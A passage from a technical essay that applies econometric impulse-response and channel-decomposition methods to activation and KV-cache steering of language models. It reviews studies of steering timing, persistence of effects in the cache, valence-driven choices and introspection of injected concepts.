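| Llama-3.1-70B, difficult maths | 66.2% | 62.7% | 73.6% |

On GSM8K, a school maths test, cache steering helped four of six models with greedy decoding, but five of the six did slightly worse with random sampling. Most of these differences were about the size of the variation between samples or smaller. Cache steering clearly makes the models write out more reasoning, but longer reasoning does not always help.

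Cache steering took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as the unmodified model, while continuous activation steering took about 15. Belitsky and colleagues also argue that cache steering is more stable, because no later layer transforms the edited keys and values. That is true at the edited token, but at later tokens each layer adds altered values to the residual stream, so the effect can still build up with depth.

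In impulse-response terms, this intervention is a pulse in time but is sustained across layers. Unlike the disturbance in an economic model, which lasts for one period, an altered cache entry stays altered for the rest of the answer. Its influence fades only if later tokens attend to it less or its effects cancel out.

### A pulse with little effect on the next token

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, concludes that a lasting effect requires repeated steering, the opposite of Zhu and Zhu's conclusion. The experiment used Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and vectors for different kinds of question, such as questions about how to implement a proposal. Morise fed the model a prepared text and added a vector at one token (a pulse) at layer 16, then used sparse autoencoders to record which features were active at layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31. Morise compared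 the features' firing rates in the experiment with their rates in a collection of questions of the intended kind, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions. The results cover 200 texts with pulses at four positions.

At the steered token, the pulse changed the divergence at all five layers, and the strength that brought the features closest to the target was similar at each. Each measurement pooled the last four tokens, so the measurement at the next token still included the steered one. A feature that fires only at the steered token would have a rate of 1/4 in both windows, even though nothing has changed at the new token. Morise therefore concludes that the true carry-over was small, although the curve for layer 16 looked almost the same at both tokens.

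With a prepared text, this result follows from the architecture. The experiment adds the vector to the residual stream at layer 16 and, as described, measures the next token only at that same layer and point. The pulse cannot reach the next token's residual stream there through the cache, so the measurement could not have found this kind of carry-over.

Morise also ran a version in which the token the model chose under the push replaced the prepared one. This can affect layer 16 because the new token enters at the bottom of the network. The curves hardly changed, so swapping one token had little effect on the average features one step later, which is evidence against a large immediate effect through the text. But many pushes may not change the chosen token at all, and one different word can lead to a very different answer twenty words later.

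The most likely explanation for the disagreement is therefore the difference in what was measured. Morise measured features at one layer one token later, averaged over texts, whereas Zhu and Zhu judged complete answers. The interventions also differ in timing. A push in the middle of a prepared text comes after much of the wording is fixed, while a push at the last prompt token comes before the first word of the answer. The choice of model seems less important, since Belitsky and colleagues nearly doubled the length of answers from a Llama model of the same generation and size with a single edit, though they edited every layer.

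A direct test would keep Morise's model and vectors but read only the new token, at layers 20 to 31. The researcher would then let the model continue freely from the same pulse and judge the finished text. If the features changed little but the text then changed a lot, the result would show that both studies are right about what they measured.

### Starting before the model commits itself

The starting point can matter as much as the duration. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models towards step-by-step reasoning and varied the generation step at which it intervened. With a steering vector that combined ten features, the effect weakened gradually as the intervention was delayed. With a single feature, the effect dropped sharply when the intervention came after the first step, and with further delay the results soon approached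 those of the unsteered model.

Much of this is due to the task. On school maths problems, the unsteered LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct mostly favoured numbers and symbols, such as "16" or a dollar sign, as its first token. Writing "16" already gives an answer, and some answers end after about three tokens, so steering that starts at the tenth token cannot affect them. Averages at late starting points can also be misleading if they include only the answers that were still running, because the model may already have been reasoning in those.

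For other behaviours, the right moment comes later. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, wanted a reasoning model to spend less time checking its own work. Steering from the first token would have been too early, so the method waits for 256 tokens, then adds a vector at each paragraph break, where the model often begins a new check with a word such as "Wait". The vector has the same norm as the activation it modifies. In Qwen3-1.7B, this reduced the number of generated tokens by 45.8% on GSM8K and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On a harder set of maths problems, it reduced tokens by 31.3% and accuracy by 3.05 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points in models of several sizes, probably because more of the checks were necessary. The small model also switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at hard problems.

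### Steering only when a monitor calls for it

*Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses LLaMA2-7B-Chat's activations to decide when to steer it toward more truthful answers. After each generated token, probes on 24 attention heads estimate the probability $p$ that the answer is going wrong. If $p$ exceeds a threshold, the method deletes the last 10 tokens, regenerates them with steering at strength $\alpha p$, and continues steering for the rest of the answer. With $\alpha = 60$, for example, a probability of 0.5 gives a strength of 30.

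They scored answers by multiplying the percentage that were truthful by the percentage that were informative:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5 |
| Same strength for every answer | 76.1 |
| Decision based on the question alone | 72.6 |
| Monitor, without going back | 62.1 |
| Monitor, going back 10 tokens | 80.6 |
| Monitor, going back 10 tokens, fixed strength | 82.1 |

Steering without going back was worse than doing nothing. Cheng and colleagues conclude that by the time the monitor detects a problem, it is too late to intervene. This fits the other evidence on timing, because the false statement is already in the text and the model has to continue from it. Adjusting the steering strength did not help on this score, though it did on multiple-choice questions.

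Steering earlier may not account for all of the gain from going back. If the model samples at random, writing the ten tokens again gives it another chance to avoid the error, even without steering. The comparisons do not include a control that goes back without steering, which would measure this effect. With greedy decoding, no such control would be needed because the model would write the same ten tokens again.

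### Why state-dependent timing is a policy

A researcher can randomly assign prompts to a monitored or an unmonitored model and compare the scores. The difference is a sound estimate of the effect of a *policy*, a rule for when and how strongly to steer. It is not an impulse response, because the steering depends on the text.

Suppose that a monitor steers a model away from hostility whenever the hostility score reaches 0.8, that all other texts score 0.3, and that steering lowers the score by 0.2. The steered texts end up at 0.6, which is 0.3 higher than the others, so steering seems to raise hostility. The same mistake made tighter policy seem to raise inflation in early vector autoregressions (VARs). Rewinding the answer and steering from an earlier point adds another complication, because the text that triggered the steering is no longer in the answer and the steering now starts before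 the point where that text appeared.

Intervening at paragraph breaks is a milder case of the same problem. Vitenko's rule does not monitor signs of doubt, but steering changes how many paragraphs the model writes and therefore how many pushes it receives, so two answers under the same rule can get very different doses. The two adaptive methods that Zhu and Zhu tested also react to the model's state, one by measuring how much a trial push would change the next-token probabilities and the other by reading a probe.

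A researcher can still use a monitor to find interesting moments. The first time it fires, they save the text and the cache, then continue from that point twice, once with a single push of fixed strength and once without. Averaging over several continuations of each history, with the same random numbers for both runs in each pair, gives a generalized impulse response for texts that have just set off the monitor. The monitor has to stay off afterwards, or it would add pushes to one run and not the other. The result may not apply to ordinary text, which the researcher can check by repeating the experiment from randomly chosen tokens in answers that never set off the monitor.

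## Separating effects carried by the text from effects carried by the cache

Suppose a researcher continues one saved text twice, once with a hostility push and once without, and the tone still differs 100 tokens later. The model may be responding to the different words now in the two texts, which is the text channel. It may also be attending to the keys and values that the push altered, which is the hidden-state channel. If the words explain the whole difference, typing them into an unsteered model would have had the same effect, and we learn little from the lasting difference about how long a concept persists in the activations.

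### The two channels in the small system

In the invented system for hostility and tone, freezing the text removes the feedback from tone to concept, so the concept halves at each token:

| Tokens after the pulse | Concept, text free | Concept, text frozen | Difference due to the text | Share due to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 19% |
| 2 | 0.408 | 0.25 | 0.158 | 39% |
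| 3 | 0.273 | 0.125 | 0.148 | 54% |
| 4 | 0.183 | 0.063 | 0.120 | 66% |

The text contributes nothing at first, but after four tokens it accounts for two thirds of the remaining effect. The total response falls smoothly throughout, so you can't tell from its shape that the effect is now carried mostly by the text rather than the cache. A push can have a lasting effect even if the activations soon lose it, because each hostile phrase in the text raises the concept again.

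### Replaying the text without steering

In a language model, we can measure the split by processing the same tokens twice. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, use the following procedure:

1. Generate a text under steering, and keep both the tokens and the cache.
2. Switch the steering off and process the same tokens from the beginning. This produces a second cache for the same text.
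3. Add the same question after each cache, with the steering still off, and compare the probabilities of the answers.

Let $Y(x, s)$ be the outcome when the context contains text $x$ and the model built its cache with steering strength $s$. The unsteered model writes $x_0$ and the steered model writes $x_\alpha$. Then

$$\underbrace{Y(x_\alpha,\alpha)-Y(x_0,0)}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{Y(x_\alpha,0)-Y(x_0,0)}_{\text{text channel}} + \underbrace{Y(x_\alpha,\alpha)-Y(x_\alpha,0)}_{\text{hidden-state channel}}$$

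The text term compares two texts, so estimating it takes many pairs of runs, ideally with shared randomness. The hidden-state term compares two caches for the same text, so if the outcome is a log-probability, two forward passes compute the term exactly for that text.

The replay should use the stored token IDs, because retokenizing the text can split it differently. At a strength of zero, the two caches should give the same answer, so comparing them helps check the code. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. It replaced documents in the prompt with precomputed caches of them, and two models each gave the same answers either way on all 700 questions.

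The replay could also settle how steering at the last prompt token can change the final line of a long answer, which Prefix Steering left open. A researcher would cut the steered answer just before that line, rebuild the cache without steering, and compare the probability of the required format under both caches. If the probability stays the same, the words written earlier are enough to explain the effect.

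The steered cache also differs at tokens where nobody intervened, because later tokens attended to the steered ones and their keys and values changed as a result. The hidden-state channel therefore includes both direct attention to the steered tokens and information passed on by the tokens in between. Replacing only the steered tokens' cache entries with their unsteered versions would separate the two.

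### Why the order can change the split

The formula above changes the text first and the cache second. We could also change the cache first:

$$Y(x_\alpha,\alpha)-Y(x_0,0) = \underbrace{Y(x_0,\alpha)-Y(x_0,0)}_{\text{hidden-state channel}} + \underbrace{Y(x_\alpha,\alpha)-Y(x_0,\alpha)}_{\text{text channel}}$$

The total effect is the same whether the text or the cache is changed first, but the split between them is the same only if the altered cache has the same effect with both texts. Suppose hostile text alone raises the log-odds of a hostile reply by 1, and an altered cache raises them by 0.5 with neutral text but by 1 with hostile text. The total effect is then 2. If the text is changed first, each channel is credited with 1. If the cache is changed first, the cache is credited with 0.5 and the text with 1.5. The difference of 0.5 is an interaction, which exists only when both have changed.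 Reporting all four values of $Y$ shows its size. In the small system the interaction is zero because the equations are linear.

Economists have the same difficulty when they divide an impulse response between channels. Wegner, Lieb and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission Channel Analysis in Dynamic Models*, consider how a rise in interest rates lowers inflation through consumption and through investment. One path runs from consumption to investment to inflation, so it could count towards either channel. If it counts towards both, the channels' effects no longer add up to the total. A language model also has mixed paths, because an altered cache can change a word, which then changes later cache entries. The replay assigns every path that passes through a changed word to the text. This convention is sensible, but another would divide the effect between text and cache differently.

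Freezing a channel can also create an unrealistic situation. Dufour and Wang (2025), in *Transmission channels, dynamic mediation, and higher-order impulse responses*, recount a dispute about why output falls after oil prices rise. Bernanke, Gertler and Watson (1997) blamed much of the fall on the central bank, based on a calculation that held its interest rate fixed. Kilian and Lewis (2011) objected that holding the rate fixed required the bank to depart greatly from its usual behaviour for a long time. They switched off only the bank's direct response to oil prices and found a much smaller role for monetary policy.

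The counterpart for a language model is a fixed text that the steered model would rarely write, such as a friendly letter under a strong hostility vector. Researchers can check for this by comparing the average log-probability of the text's tokens with and without steering. A large drop under steering means the experiment combines states and words that would rarely occur together.

Dufour and Wang also divide each channel's contribution into an exposure margin (how much the shock moves the intermediate variable) and a propagation margin (how much that movement affects the outcome). A channel contributes only if both are nonzero. In their analysis of news about oil supply, the central bank's rate contributes little because the shock hardly moves it. Contributions can also cancel, as in one of their examples, where a shock lowers the outcome directly by 0.08 and raises it through another variable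 by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The text and the cache could offset each other in the same way, which is a reason to measure both even when steering seems to have no effect.

### A choice between two zones

Berg and Kaiser used the replay to study valence, meaning how positive or negative a state is. They built a vector for each of seven open-weight models from short first-person passages, with 56 passages for each of four positive states, such as relief, and four negative states, such as dread. They subtracted the mean activation for the negative passages from that for the positive ones, then removed the ten directions in which neutral passages varied most. They applied the vector at the middle layer. Doses of 1 and −1 were the strongest at which the text stayed coherent.

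In each session, the model visited two places with meaningless labels, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. On each visit, it wrote a few sentences about its experience there. Steering was on during visits to one zone, chosen at random, and off during visits to the other. Then, with steering off, the model had to name the zone it wanted to continue in. The outcome was the log-probability of the steered zone's label minus that of the other label.

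The main results are for OLMo-2-32B. Over 300 sessions, a more positive dose made the descriptions of the steered zone more positive and the model more likely to choose it. Much of the effect on the choice could be a response to the descriptions. For instance, one zone might have a babbling brook and the other a silence that is "crushing my chest". Reprocessing the transcripts without steering confirmed that the words alone shifted the choice. But the choice generally depended more strongly on the dose when the original cache was kept, so the cache carried an additional effect.

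That additional effect might depend on the unusual text that steering produced. To rule this out, Berg and Kaiser ran a second design in which the model wrote all the descriptions without steering. They then ran the model on this same text at several doses, steering only at the tokens of one zone's visits. In 160 sessions, the margin still rose steadily with the dose.

The two designs measure the hidden-state channel in the two possible orders. The original design changes the cache behind steered text, and the fixed-text design changes it behind ordinary text. The two designs gave similar estimates across the models. The estimates differed detectably in only three models, by 11 to 16% of the effect. The interaction was therefore small for this outcome, so the split between text and cache hardly depended on the order.

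Five of the seven models had a robust hidden-state effect: OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B did not. Size does not explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, had the effect, and Qwen3-14B had it while the larger Qwen3-32B did not.

### Controls for the hidden-state effect

Random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero. Berg and Kaiser also built vectors for three unrelated contrasts (indoor and outdoor, large and small, fast and slow) and injected them at the same length. In the five models with a robust effect, these vectors moved the choice less than valence did. Some moved the choice in the same direction whether the dose was positive or negative, which suggests a general tendency to avoid the steered zone rather than a response to the concept.

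When the final question asked which zone the model would rather *avoid*, the effect changed sign in every model that had shown it. If steering had only made one label more prominent in the context, the model would have named that zone more often whatever the question. Averaged over the two questions, with the sign reversed for "avoid", the valence vector had a larger effect than any of 24 random vectors in all seven models. In Qwen3-32B, this advantage came entirely from the "avoid" question. In Gemma, the effect shrank at the highest doses, where the model tended to reject any zone with steering.

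Negative steering during the replay could reverse the preference for a zone even when the text described it positively, so the cache could outweigh the text. Most models could still repeat the first passage about a zone word for word after strong steering, so they had not lost the text. Mistral and Gemma were exceptions at high doses. The effect also remained when the visits contained only the zone's label and an empty reply.

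More exposures and higher doses both made the effect larger. With the total strength held constant, one concentrated exposure tended to have a larger effect than several weaker ones. If the effects of exposures simply added up in the cache, splitting one into several should have made little difference. The difference may arise from how a strong exposure changes the keys, and therefore attention, but separating the contributions of keys and values showed no consistent pattern across models.

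In a further test, the passages described visits by a person called Maya, and steering was applied only to the passage tokens, not to the zone's name or the prompts. In the three models tested, the effect on the model's own choice was 0.99 to 1.08 times as large as when the passages described its own visits. Predictions for a third person who had never been to either zone also shifted. At later tokens, the model seems to use a value attached to the place, which had to get there from the words of the description.

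These experiments show that an effect can persist after steering ends, but they do not measure how it decays. The margin combines the effects of all six steered visits. With replies of up to 70 tokens, the first visit may come hundreds of tokens before the final question, while the last comes directly before it. Steering a single visit and varying its position would measure the effect at different distances from the question.

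### The same push at four stages of training

How a model was trained also affects whether a trace in the cache influences a later choice. Berg and Kaiser compared four checkpoints of OLMo-2-32B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example answers, one trained by direct preference optimisation (which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers), and the final model. All four processed the same 80 transcripts, with the same vector at the same tokens.

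The effects carried by the text and by the cache were both small in the base model and grew during fine-tuning. Most of the increase happened during preference optimisation, and the last stage of training added nothing. Vectors built separately from each checkpoint pointed in almost the same direction and gave nearly the same results. The valence direction therefore existed before the model used it to choose between zones.

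In Dufour and Wang's terms, exposure was about the same at every stage while propagation changed. But the effect carried by the text grew along with the effect carried by the hidden states, so training probably did not specifically improve the cache's memory. A simpler explanation is that training taught the model to let valence guide its choices, wherever the valence came from. It may also matter that a base model is less used to following an instruction to reply with only a name.

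### Asking a model about an earlier injection

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, asked the model about a trace directly instead of inferring it from a zone choice. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B at layers 21 to 42 of 64 while it built the cache for an opening message and a prepared reply. The vectors represented nine concepts, such as cats, death and programming. They then switched the steering off, asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and measured the probability that it would continue "The answer is" with "yes". The text was the same with and without the injection, so any difference in that probability had to come through the cache.

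With a plain explanation of the experiment, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. With a document that explained how information flows through the cache and summarised earlier evidence of introspection, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The document was part of the opening message, so it also gave the researchers more tokens to steer. Filler text of equal length had only a minor effect with the plain explanation, which suggests that the document's content mattered more than the additional steering. In Llama-3.3-70B, however, accuracy fell from 75.2% without the document to 37.9% with it.

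The final probabilities also understated the effect of injection on the hidden states. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted each layer's activations into word probabilities, the difference between injected and normal runs appeared at about layer 48 and peaked around layers 58 to 62. In the injected runs, the probability of "yes" approached 100% in those peak layers, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers of the model. A researcher who measures only the output may therefore miss an effect that is strong a few layers earlier.

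### Detection or a general shift towards "yes"

Injecting a concept vector can make a model more likely to answer "yes" even when it hasn't detected the injection. *Detecting the Disturbance* injected concept vectors at the tokens of one sentence in Llama-3.1-8B and asked the model whether there had been an injected thought. At the lowest layer, accuracy reached 97.3% after adjusting for the model's usual preference for "no". But the same injections also shifted the model toward "yes" on factual questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" In one setting, the score of "yes" relative to "no" rose by 3.19 for the detection question and by 3.22 for the factual ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases correlated at 0.999.

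Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had also used factual controls, on which the probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it seems. A rise from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 82, but the same multiplication would take a factual question from 0.001% to only 0.08%, which would pass the control. Comparing log-odds would have been a fairer test. Questions with common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, started closer to 50% and shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points, in several conditions more than the question about the injection.

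Other results are harder to explain by a uniform shift. With a poetic document in place of the informative one, injection lowered the probability of "yes" from a baseline of 47%. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. The model could also pick the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list, which a preference for "yes" cannot explain. At layer 62, accuracy was 99.9% for programming and 89% for death, but zero for cats and bread. In the best of 24 prompt conditions, the answers contained 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17.

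*Detecting the Disturbance* found something similar with a better-controlled question. The model could identify which of ten sentences had received the injection with up to 88% accuracy, against 10% by chance. It could also compare the strengths of two injections with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities required early-layer injections, and accuracy at identifying the sentence fell to chance for injections beyond layer 8.

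Picking the right concept or sentence doesn't show that a model recognises an interference with its own activations. A lasting trace of "death" could make the model more likely to pick "death" from the list without any such recognition. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. But the cache can carry information about the content and location of the steering after it has ended, and this weaker conclusion is useful for tracing a concept's effects.

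Traces may also last without a question prompting them. According to Berg and Kaiser, *Persistence and introspection of emotion features* (Sauers and colleagues, April 2026) reports that short steering interventions can leave emotion-related traces in the activations hundreds of tokens later. We can attribute such a trace to the hidden-state channel only if the tokens are the same in both runs. Otherwise, emotional words in the steered text could renew it, as in the small system. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes emotion representations that track the emotion relevant at the current token. If a calm passage follows a frightening one, these representations should change with the text, even if the earlier tokens' cache entries still encode fear.

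### Edits that barely change later tokens

The best evidence for a weak hidden-state channel comes from VERS, the method that shortens mathematical reasoning by steering at paragraph breaks. Vitenko was concerned that the edits might accumulate in the cache and damage the model, and that the short answers would then be a symptom of that damage. To check, Vitenko processed 789 steered answers from Qwen3-1.7B (1.93 million tokens) twice, once with the edits at the paragraph breaks and once without them.

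The edit typically changed the probability of the token directly after a steered break by a factor of 793. These tokens made up about 1% of the total. The edits could affect the probabilities of all other tokens only through the cache. For these other tokens, the median ratio of the probability with the edits to the probability without them was 1.00. The ratio was between 0.8 and 1.2 for 99.1% of them and exceeded 10 for only 30.

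The result rules out a large general disturbance, but it is weaker evidence against small effects at important points in the answer. The remaining 0.9% amounts to about 22 tokens per answer, and the argument could change direction at a few of them. Many words and digits in a calculation are also nearly certain given what precedes them, so their probabilities would stay close to 1 with almost any cache. A separate analysis of tokens where the unsteered model spread its probability over several options would be more informative.

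In an earlier test with a similar vector, steering removed 99 to 100% of the paragraphs that began with doubt throughout the first 50 paragraphs of the answer. This doesn't require a lasting trace, because the method steers again at every paragraph break. Each intervention changes the first word of the next paragraph, and the text then carries the reasoning forward until the next break.

### Build-up over a conversation

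Vitenko cites work by Kang and colleagues (2026) in which steering at every token made the output incoherent after a few turns of conversation. In this problem, known as KV-cache contamination, each edited token leaves altered keys and values in the cache. The model uses them to compute new tokens, which the steering then edits as well.

Accumulation can level off. In the small system, a unit push at every token raises the concept until it settles at 2 with the text frozen and at 2.86 with the text free. But a strength that is safe at one token can still be too high when applied at every token, because the final level is two or three times that of a single push.

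Incoherent output after several turns could also come from the text channel, because a model with its own broken sentences in its context is likely to write more of them. The replay tests this by rebuilding the cache without steering. If the model becomes coherent again, the altered cache entries caused the problem. If it keeps writing nonsense, the text alone is enough to sustain the incoherence. To test the cache alone, the researcher can build a steered cache for a coherent conversation and check whether the next reply breaks down.

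### What could reconcile the results

The studies differ in how much of the cache they altered. VERS edits about 3 to 5% of the tokens, whereas Berg and Kaiser steered about half of the conversation, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues steered the entire opening turn. If a later token's attention were spread evenly, about 4% of it would go to edited tokens in VERS and about 50% in Berg and Kaiser's study. Steering at every token of a long conversation would bring the share close to 100%.

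The depth of an intervention also determines how many layers hold directly altered keys and values. VERS intervenes about 70% of the way up, so only around a quarter of the layers hold them. Berg and Kaiser steered at the middle layer, so half of the layers did. The injections that *Detecting the Disturbance* could localise best were near the bottom, so most of the layers did.

The researchers' choice of measurement is probably just as important. The next digit of a calculation has little to do with whether the model was inclined to doubt an earlier step, so retrieving that information through attention would not help predict the digit. A question about which zone to revisit makes the descriptions relevant again. In Dufour and Wang's terms, the exposure could be substantial in both cases but the propagation close to zero in the calculation. A related limit appears in *What Survives When Activation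 Steering Is Used as Memory*, which stores the effect of an earlier conversation as one average shift in the activations, then adds that shift in a later conversation without the original text. Only what is the same for every later question survives, and a general attitude can meet this condition more easily than a specific fact.

Differences in measurement sensitivity can also make results from the same model appear to conflict. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Detecting the Disturbance* could no longer locate injections beyond layer 8, but Berg and Kaiser found a valence effect from layer 16. The first test requires the number of the correct sentence to score above the nine others. The second measures an average difference in log-probabilities, which can reveal a shift that rarely changes the top answer.

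The choice of text is another possible reason. Vitenko replayed answers that already lacked most of their doubts, so the model had few places to express any, even with the normal cache restored. The edits might have a larger effect if the replayed answer were an ordinary one. The zone experiments found little difference between the two kinds of text, but that result may not apply to reasoning.

Even so, the cache may usually have a weaker effect than the text. In *Knowledge Packs*, editing the cached values to change a model's coding style scored 1.93 to 2.47, compared with 3.67 to 3.80 for putting the corresponding text in the prompt. The test had only 15 coding tasks, and a better edit might do more.

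A direct test would apply the VERS doubt vector at the paragraph breaks of unsteered answers while building the cache, leaving the text unchanged. The researcher would measure the probabilities of the later tokens, then ask the model whether the solution needs another check. Repeating this with 5%, 50% and 100% of the tokens steered, and at two different layers, would show whether the share of steered tokens or the layer matters. If the probabilities stay the same but the model's answer to the question changes, the cache has kept the effect of the steering and the model uses it only when it is relevant. If both stay the same even at 100%, the doubt vector has a much weaker effect through the hidden states than valence does.

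## Estimating the response at each later token

A push at one token can change hundreds of later predictions, and running the model with and without the push gives a separate difference for each of them. The simplest estimate of an impulse response averages these differences over prompts, one horizon at a time. If $Y_{i,h}$ is the outcome for prompt $i$ measured $h$ tokens after the push, the estimate is

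$$\hat\beta_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(Y_{i,h}^{\text{push}} - Y_{i,h}^{\text{no push}}\right)$$

Its standard error is the standard deviation of the $N$ differences divided by $\sqrt{N}$. The calculation needs no assumption about how quickly the effect fades.

### When the average difference is enough

This estimator is usually enough for a single pulse at a site chosen in advance. In a fixed-text run, each difference is exact for its text, so the only uncertainty comes from the choice of texts. Free-running generation adds sampling noise, which shared random numbers reduce.

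Pairs of runs on the same prompt are not independent, so the standard error should be computed from the average for each prompt. Suppose the true effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1, and sampling noise gives each pair of runs a further standard deviation of 0.3. With 20 pairs for each of 50 prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.01/50 + 0.09/1000} = 0.017$. Treating the 1,000 pairs as independent would understate it as 0.010. If the researcher wants only the overall average, it is better to run one pair on each of 1,000 prompts, which takes the same number of runs and reduces the standard error to 0.010.

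Answers that end early can hide an effect at later tokens. Suppose pushing the model toward hostility turns half of the answers into curt refusals that stop before token 50, and leaves the other half unchanged. At token 50, only the unchanged answers are still running, so the measured effect is zero. A researcher can avoid this by choosing prompts that produce long answers, or by deciding beforehand how to score an answer that has ended. A plot of the share of answers still running at each token, placed below the effect curve, will show whether early endings are a problem.

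Paired runs take a lot of compute when the researcher wants the response to a push at every position of a long answer, because each position needs its own run. They are impossible if someone else has already run the experiment and kept only the steered texts. A regression can help in both situations.

### One regression for each horizon

In the local projections that Òscar Jordà proposed in 2005, the regression for horizon $h$ is

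$$y_{t+h} = a_h + \beta_h s_t + b_h' x_t + v_{t+h}$$

Here $s_t$ is the push at token $t$, $y_{t+h}$ is the outcome $h$ tokens later, $a_h$ is a constant, $x_t$ contains the control variables, $b_h$ contains their coefficients, and $v_{t+h}$ is the error. The coefficients $\beta_0, \beta_1, \beta_2, \dots$ form the impulse response. Inoue, Jordà and Kuersteiner (2023) point out in *Inference for Local Projections* that if the push is on or off at random and there are no controls, $\hat\beta_h$ is the average outcome with the push minus the average outcome without it. The paired estimate makes the same comparison more precisely, because it matches each steered run with an unsteered run of the same prompt.

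Economists often need controls to isolate the shock. Assigning the push at random removes that need, but controls can still make the estimate more precise. If the outcome just before the push explains three quarters of the later variation, including it as a control halves the standard error, as would collecting four times as much data. Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend controlling for several past values of the outcome and of the shock, along with anything else that strongly predicts either. For a language model, the prompt and the token's position in the text are good candidates, since activations change systematically with position.

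The controls should be variables measured before the push. Controlling for the words the model writes afterwards would remove the effect that the push has through those words. Later pushes can also be controls if the researcher assigned them independently, because the first push cannot have affected them.

### Errors within one generation

The errors in these regressions overlap. Take a tone score that keeps a fraction $\rho$ of its previous value and receives a new disturbance $u$ at each token. The error in predicting it $h$ tokens ahead is

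$$v_{t+h} = u_{t+h} + \rho u_{t+h-1} + \dots + \rho^{h-1}u_{t+1}$$

At a horizon of ten tokens, the errors for two neighbouring starting points share nine of their ten disturbances. Jordà originally handled this overlap with Newey–West standard errors, which estimate the correlation between nearby observations and allow for it.

Later work found a simpler solution. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller showed in 2021 that the precision of $\hat\beta_h$ depends on the product of the error and the shock. If the shock can't be predicted from its past or future values, and the regression includes lagged controls, these products are uncorrelated even though the errors are correlated. Montiel Olea and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary standard errors that allow only for unequal variances. Deciding each push by an independent coin flip guarantees that the shock meets its condition.

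Another source of dependence in language-model data is that some generations respond more strongly than others, so all the tokens in a responsive generation shift the estimate in the same direction. Clustering standard errors by generation accounts for this. If a prompt has several generations, the standard errors should be clustered by prompt instead.

### Fitting a VAR and running it forward

The alternative is to fit a VAR once and run it forward. Choosing a VAR doesn't change what counts as a shock, so it can't solve an identification problem. Plagborg-Møller and Wolf proved in 2021 that VARs and local projections estimate the same response if both include enough past values, or lags. Montiel Olea and colleagues report that with $p$ lags, the two estimates tend to be close up to horizon $p$ and may differ widely after it.

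In their example, a series keeps 85% of its previous value and also receives 10% of the previous disturbance. Two steps after a unit shock, the true response is $0.85^2 + 0.1 \times 0.85 = 0.81$. An autoregression with one lag omits the delayed disturbance. With unlimited data, it estimates a persistence of 0.874, which gives a two-step response of $0.874^2 = 0.76$. A local projection with one lagged control gives estimates centred close to the true response, but they are more spread out because it estimates each horizon separately.

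Economists face a real dilemma here. In simulations based on US data, Montiel Olea and colleagues found that VARs usually had the smaller mean squared error. But when a standard statistical criterion chose the number of lags, it chose about two on average, and most of the VARs' 90% confidence intervals contained the true response less than 80% of the time beyond the second quarter. There is also a formula for the largest possible bias of a VAR, measured in its own standard errors:

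$$\frac{|\text{bias}|}{\text{SE}_{\text{VAR}}} \le \sqrt{T\mathcal{M}}\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{SE}_{\text{LP}}^2}{\text{SE}_{\text{VAR}}^2} - 1}$$

$T$ is the number of observations, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the share of the error's variance that comes from past shocks the VAR has missed. With 100 observations, a share of 1% and a VAR standard error 0.4 times that of the local projection, the bias can reach 2.3 standard errors. A nominal 90% interval would then contain the true value less than 30% of the time.

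With 20,000 tokens and the other numbers unchanged, the limit is 32 standard errors. This figure is a rough guide because the formula assumes only slight misspecification, but more data clearly reduce the noise without changing the bias. Since a language model can generate as much data as the budget allows, the main advantage of a VAR matters less, and local projections are the better default.

### Why distant attention is hard for a VAR

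Attention gives a transformer direct access to tokens far back in the text. Suppose a push at a character's name raises the hostility of the next few words, and the effect then fades. Fifty tokens after the push, the name appears again, attention retrieves the altered keys and values, and the tone rises by 0.3. A stable VAR with four lags, fitted to the tone and the concept reading, predicts each token's values from only the previous four tokens, so it continues the early decline towards zero and misses the later rise. The regression for horizon 50 estimates that rise because it compares the tone at that token with and without the push.

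In principle, one lag would be enough if the VAR included the whole KV cache, which contains everything the model keeps from earlier tokens besides the tokens themselves. But the cache grows with every token and has far too many entries for a regression. The alternative is to include many lags of a few summary measures. With ten measures and 200 lags, the VAR has 20,000 coefficients plus intercepts.

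Local projections also have difficulty with retrieval when its timing varies. If the name returns anywhere from 41 to 60 tokens after the push, with each distance equally likely, a response of 0.3 at its return averages only 0.3/20 = 0.015 at each of those horizons, which few experiments could distinguish from zero. It is better to measure the outcome at the second mention of the name, wherever it falls. This is safe in a fixed text, but in free-running generation the push may affect whether and when the name returns, and the researcher would then be comparing different kinds of text.

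### Steering each token at random

A researcher can steer at each token independently with probability $p$ and estimate the responses to all the pulses together, instead of making one pulse per run. Eshraghi and colleagues already steer this way, but they score whole answers. Estimating an impulse response requires an outcome at every token, such as a probe reading or a log-probability.

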